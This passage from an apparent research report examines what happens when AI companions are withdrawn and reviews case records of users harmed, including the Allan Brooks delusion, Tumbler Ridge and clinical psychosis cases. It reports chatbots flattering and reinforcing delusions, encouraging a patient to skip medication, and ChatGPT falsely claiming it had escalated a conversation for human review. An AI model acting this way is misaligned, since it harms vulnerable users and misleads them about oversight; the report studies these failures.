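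In the months before China's new national rules took effect on 15 July 2026, several major services there restricted or retired companions that users had made. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies about these changes on the social network RedNote. The paper doesn't claim that the rules forced any particular closure, since other services made adjustments and stayed open.

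Users kept what they could of the original companion, moved to another service, or tried to rebuild the companion on their own equipment, which took skill and money. Saved conversations often weren't enough, as people also looked for a companion that had familiar expressions and a familiar attitude towards them, and could use their shared history. Some decided not to invest any more in the relationship, which is the closest these studies come to an interruption. Yuan and colleagues were studying the range of responses, so they can't say how many people did this or whether it lasted.

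Letting users export their chats and move gradually to another service should make losing a companion less painful, but it also makes it easier to continue the dependence there, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Refusing to help doesn't guarantee that users will move on either. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains that grief for a changed companion is often ambiguous because the user may believe it has died while a chatbot with the same name still answers. A farewell conversation and a firm end date might help people let go, though nobody has shown that they reduce dependence.

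### Character.AI's teenagers

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, following lawsuits and pressure from regulators after a 14-year-old user's suicide. It first limited these users to two hours of conversation a day, then removed open-ended chat on 25 November.

The best evidence of how teenagers saw such limits comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). It analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, covering many chatbots. A language model had classified the posts as likely to be by 13- to 17-year-olds, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

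One writer had used an app to manage their mental health but, as a minor, no longer could. Others said teenagers used companions mainly for comfort and creativity, and asked for sensible limits on sexual content instead of a complete ban. They also wanted time to adjust and a replacement for what they were losing. Another person stopped using a platform when it asked for a face scan, so age checks can drive away even users who might have passed.

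These accounts shouldn't settle whether a ban is right. People are worse off when they lose something that helps them, but they also describe harmful habits as ways of coping. In the same study, one writer had a panic attack when they found a chatbot site was unavailable, and others had given up sleep and schoolwork. Teenagers like these may benefit most from losing access, but also find it hardest.

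There are no known published figures on where Character.AI's teenage users went. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have switched apps or lied about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that the service's age limits were easy to get around with a false birth date and that, according to anecdotal reports, young people still gained access.

### Which safeguards companion users accept

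Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults with AI companions in November 2025, between GPT-4o's two removals, for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. Participants generally accepted intervention in a crisis and some protection for children. One supported guardrails for suicide or paedophilia, but not if they "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

Some participants disliked safety routing. One whose message had triggered it noticed a colder tone and a blue badge under the reply, and said it felt like a punishment for having a feeling. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which don't change the conversation itself.

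That preference is awkward for providers. Users accept a fixed disclaimer easily because it changes so little, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment a plain AI label had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt towards a chatbot. Changing a chatbot's personality might do more to weaken an attachment, but these users resent that most. They would probably object less if the company explained the change in advance and let them appeal, two of the improvements that Eom and colleagues suggest.

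Some participants in the study by Eom and colleagues kept using AI companions even though they knew the danger. One said she could see how emotionally dependent she was on ChatGPT, and described her shock when GPT-4o disappeared in August. Another deleted a companion that kept becoming sexual, but had similar trouble on other platforms. The study recruited only from Reddit communities about AI companions, so it mostly missed people who had recognised the danger and left.

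### How many people stop by themselves

Some people quit without a ban or a retirement. In the Character.AI survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 returning participants (25%) had done so. The paper describes them in one place as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots, so a few may only have changed apps.

Only 37% of the original participants returned. The true share who stopped could range from 9%, if everyone missing had carried on, to 72%, if they had all quit. Neither extreme is likely, because most of the missing people had left the survey site that recruited them, and their leaving probably had little to do with their chatbot use.

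Probably fewer than 25% of heavy users stopped. People whose chatbot use was more a part of everyday life were less likely to return for the second survey, and those who did return were more likely to have continued. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with nearly double the odds of continuing, which would lower the share who stopped from about one in four at the average to one in seven. Using the chatbot mainly for companionship made no clear difference, which suggests that an established habit makes stopping harder than the kind of conversation does.

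Quitting can also take several attempts. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* sorted posts from two Reddit communities about the harms of AI, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. About 13% of the posts were mainly about relapse, recovery and support, nearly as many as were about addiction itself. One person who had depended on a chatbot for about a year wanted to stop after it wrote something disgusting, so unpleasant behaviour by a chatbot may lead some people to quit.

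These figures give a rough baseline for judging the effect of withdrawing a companion. If 25% of users stop over a year at a steady rate, only about 1% would stop in any two weeks. A company that retired a companion and lost 10% of its regular users in two weeks could be fairly sure that the retirement caused the increase. It would still need to find out whether those users had become less dependent or had moved the companion to another service.

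## Case records of flagged users

Individual cases show what a company could have seen, what it did, and what then happened to the person. Surveys and averages leave out this sequence. In several of the cases below, the help that worked came from outside the company.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient, and he warned government authorities in the US and Canada.

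*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted about 300 hours over roughly three weeks, or around 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. A timer could have flagged him without analyzing what he wrote, but ChatGPT had no break reminders until that August.

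OpenAI also had tools that could have detected the pattern. In March 2025 it had released classifiers, developed with the MIT Media Lab, for studying emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT conversations. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

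Those flags date from months after the conversation. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff found it unclear whether OpenAI was running any safety classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time, and Futurism noted that the company had not said it was using these. The case therefore shows that OpenAI had a suitable tool and that nobody stepped in, but not that staff saw a warning and ignored it.

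Adler's percentages also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o agreed too readily with many users, so the same classifiers might flag many harmless chats. OpenAI would have needed to know how many before choosing a cutoff.

Filters for overt harm would probably have missed Brooks anyway, because for most of the three weeks he was excited, not suicidal. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that such filters are poor at detecting a belief that grows a little with each exchange. They ran 300 short conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Simulated users can't show how real people would react, but the result illustrates why a system that checks one message at a time may find nothing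 alarming.

Brooks became less certain when none of the authorities answered. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real.

Gemini may have answered differently because it had not spent three weeks helping to build the theory. Starting a new chat with the same model might have some of the same benefit. Adler recommends nudging users to do this, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. But turning to a second chatbot doesn't reliably help. Some members of the Human Line, a support group Brooks helped found, have had disturbing experiences with Gemini and Claude too.

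### What OpenAI did when Brooks reported it

After his delusion had ended, Brooks told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later that the conversation was "marked for human review". Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review and can't tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. A user in danger who believed such a reply might wait for help that wasn't coming.

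Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked the team to pass his report to the safety or legal staff. The next reply was a general explanation of chatbot errors, with advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

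This is a better example of an unanswered warning than the classifier results. Brooks had described the harm himself and asked for the right department, so no one had to infer anything from his chats.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's replies to people in distress. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the support team's answers.

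Brooks, who is now in therapy and sued OpenAI in November 2025, told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deep shame after his delusion ended. A provider that talks someone out of a delusion should therefore expect the following days to be risky, and a single firm reply with no follow-up could leave the person alone during that time.

### A devoted user and a newspaper article

James, who asked NPR to use only his middle name, closely fits this report's definition of devotion. He believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down.

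He was still planning the rescue when he read a *New York Times* article about Brooks. Within a few paragraphs he recognised his own story. He sent the article to friends, who had known about an exciting AI project but not how deeply he believed in it, and then joined the Human Line.

A warning from OpenAI might have made things worse, since James was hiding from OpenAI. Brooks was a stranger who had no stake in the chatbot and had been through the same thing. One recovery is weak evidence that this approach works in general, but a provider could easily test it by showing flagged users an account by someone who had recovered.

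The Human Line has around 200 members. Some are recovering from a delusion, and others are relatives of people who still have one. James values the group because people there disagree with him and don't answer at once. Another moderator, Dex, described members who had recently given up a delusion but still talked about their chatbot with reverence. A company that counted the end of a delusion as an interruption would therefore be counting too early, because devotion to the chatbot can outlast the false belief.

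### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account for violence. The case is therefore a test of bans and police referral, and not of any treatment for dependence. The events ran as follows:

1. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Reviewers banned it but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O’Leary later put it.
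2. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*.
3. After the police had announced her name, OpenAI found that she had also used a second account and gave it to them, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported.

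Unlike in Brooks's case, the detection and human review both worked as designed. The company had a chance to respond in June, eight months before the killings, but it only banned her account, which did not keep her off ChatGPT. When reviewers close an account that worries them, they also can no longer see what its owner writes next.

O'Leary later said that OpenAI would now refer the account, so the rule has changed, but we don't know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police might have visited and found weapons or a plan, or they might have found nothing they could act on. The effect of one visit also might not have lasted eight months.

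Outsiders can't yet judge how clear the warning was. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, the company refused to give the province the chat history. After a massacre, almost any violent message looks like an obvious sign. The reviewers in June didn't know a massacre would follow, and they were probably also reading similar messages from people who never hurt anyone.

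The messages may become public through the courts. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities. Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits, and staff and students at the school filed another 30 in September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation.

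### Adam Raine and Alex Taylor

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life after confiding suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

That month OpenAI described, without naming any user, how its safeguards could fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a person first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked.

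At that point, OpenAI's published safeguards for a suicidal teenager were all inside the chat, and parental alerts were still a month away. These alerts are the response designed for a case like this one, but an alert might not arrive, given the missing alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

A safeguard did activate in the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Nolan recounts that in April 2025 Taylor came to believe he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had murdered her. On 25 April he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and expected to die. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger. The safety filters then took effect, and ChatGPT tried to calm him and urged him to get help.

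On the same day, Taylor's father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. The police shot and killed Taylor when he reportedly charged at them. ChatGPT's last replies would have scored well on a scripted test, but they came only hours before his death, after it had already reinforced his delusion.

Adler mentions a user, apparently Taylor, who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. If this was Taylor, he may have believed that people at the company already knew what he was planning. His case also suggests that referrals can be dangerous, because a relative called to get him medical care and the police response ended in his death.

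Crisis messages can fail more than once for the same person. Many of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, and Stanford's summary of the study suggests that giving them hotline numbers may not be effective. It says crisis responders could review flagged chats instead. However, people who called a hotline and recovered were less likely to be in a study of people whom chatbots had harmed.

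### Recoveries under medical care

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the case that comes closest to an interruption, that of a 19-year-old man with psychosis. He spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called "Noah" and considered it the only one who understood him. Noah agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. His clinicians learned through a peer-support worker he trusted how much he relied on the chatbot.

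His clinicians switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They talked with him about the specific harm that advice from the chatbot, Noah, had done, rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. They agreed with him that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. He would get his main support from an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

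Over about three months, his delusions weakened, he used the chatbot less and he went to more groups. He also said he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him. His use, attachment and social life all improved, and no provider safeguard has been shown to improve all three. But three months is short, and his condition closely followed how reliably he had his injections, so the medication may explain most of the improvement.

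A second case shows that a better model may achieve little by itself. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues treated a 26-year-old medical professional who believed that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find (*You're Not Crazy*, 2025). GPT-4o warned her that it could never replace him and that a full copy of his mind wasn't possible, but later it also told her, "You're not crazy." Her delusions cleared up during a week in hospital with antipsychotic medication.

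Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant medication. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and returned to hospital. Pierre and colleagues note that this second delusion developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. GPT-5 would have scored better than the earlier model on OpenAI's tests, but the patient still relapsed. The lost sleep and the change of medication are more likely causes than anything GPT-5 wrote, so a chatbot's replies alone are a poor measure of a user's recovery.

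Doctors have also tried taking the chatbot away. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. He refused an antipsychotic, citing advice from ChatGPT. The hospital detained him, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He later accepted the medication, and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He agreed to keep the restriction when he went home. He still needed another six weeks in a private hospital, where his remaining symptoms cleared up without medication.

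Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause than the chatbot. The patient recalled ignoring his family, friends and doctors as he became attached to ChatGPT. He later put the same prompt into a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or another health professional.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for comfort in an unhappy marriage. Over a year her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, until she became convinced that her husband was secretly writing the replies. Her symptoms faded over several weeks with medication, sleep, psychotherapy, lessons on how chatbots work and less time using one. Treuer and Incze caution that the illness may have come first, since people who are lonely or becoming psychotic may seek out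 a chatbot.

All of these patients received medication at some point, and most had been sleeping badly. None of the cases shows how much stopping the chatbot helped, apart from the rest of the treatment. Even so, they are evidence against relying only on a pause in chatbot use for someone who is already psychotic.

### What relatives and companies can each see

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia and strange behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said that she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and that it was "like a replacement friend".

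Her mania cleared up within three weeks of intensive treatment at home, though she had a depressive episode about two months after first going to hospital. Doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder. Energy drinks and a probable viral infection may also have contributed.

The girl's parents could see that she wasn't sleeping but didn't know what the chatbot was telling her, while the company that ran it had the messages but couldn't see her at home. Shah and Morrin's patient also went to hospital because his partner and a friend were worried about his behaviour. These cases are the best argument for alerts about more than self-harm. A short message to the girl's parents two months earlier could have helped them connect her sleeplessness to the chatbot, though they might have dismissed it as a teenage crush.

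### Why successes rarely become cases

OpenAI has cited two police referrals, in Brazil and Florida, as successes, but both concerned alleged violence, and the Brazilian man denies guilt. A successful alert about self-harm or dependence would be much harder to find. If a friend got a Trusted Contact message, phoned that evening and kept visiting, and the user gradually stopped needing the chatbot, neither of them would have much reason to tell a journalist. OpenAI would see only that the user had stopped writing, and even the friend couldn't be sure that anything terrible would have happened without the call.

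Failures are easier to find because a death or a breakdown can lead to a lawsuit, a news investigation or a published transcript. This selection can be strong, as in the early history of the Human Line. Etienne Brisson, one of its founders, searched Reddit for people describing experiences like his relative's and wrote to about 25 of them. Ten replied, and he counted six deaths or hospitalisations among them, according to NPR. He had gone looking for serious cases, so the 60% rate can't be applied to everyone with chatbot delusions.

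A collection of cases can be misleading about how often alerts work. Suppose a company sends 1,000 alerts, of which 900 help and 100 fail. If the public hears about half the failures and 1% of the successes, it will know of 50 failures and nine successes. About 85% of the known cases would be failures, even though 90% of the alerts helped.

Companies' own evidence tends to have the opposite bias. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so averaging the two kinds of evidence wouldn't cancel them out.

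Cases are also weak evidence about causes. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) reviews reports drawn largely from the media and court documents, and concludes that they can't reliably show whether chatbot use helped bring on a psychosis or an existing illness came to focus on the chatbot. This matters for safeguards because removing the chatbot might help a lot in the first situation but very little in the second.

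A provider could find some of the successes missing from its case records by asking each Trusted Contact, a month after an alert, whether they reached the person, whether the alert was justified, and how the person is now. Many contacts wouldn't answer, and those who did couldn't know what would have happened without the alert. But the answers, published with the total number of alerts, would at least show how many alerts led to a conversation between the contact and the user.
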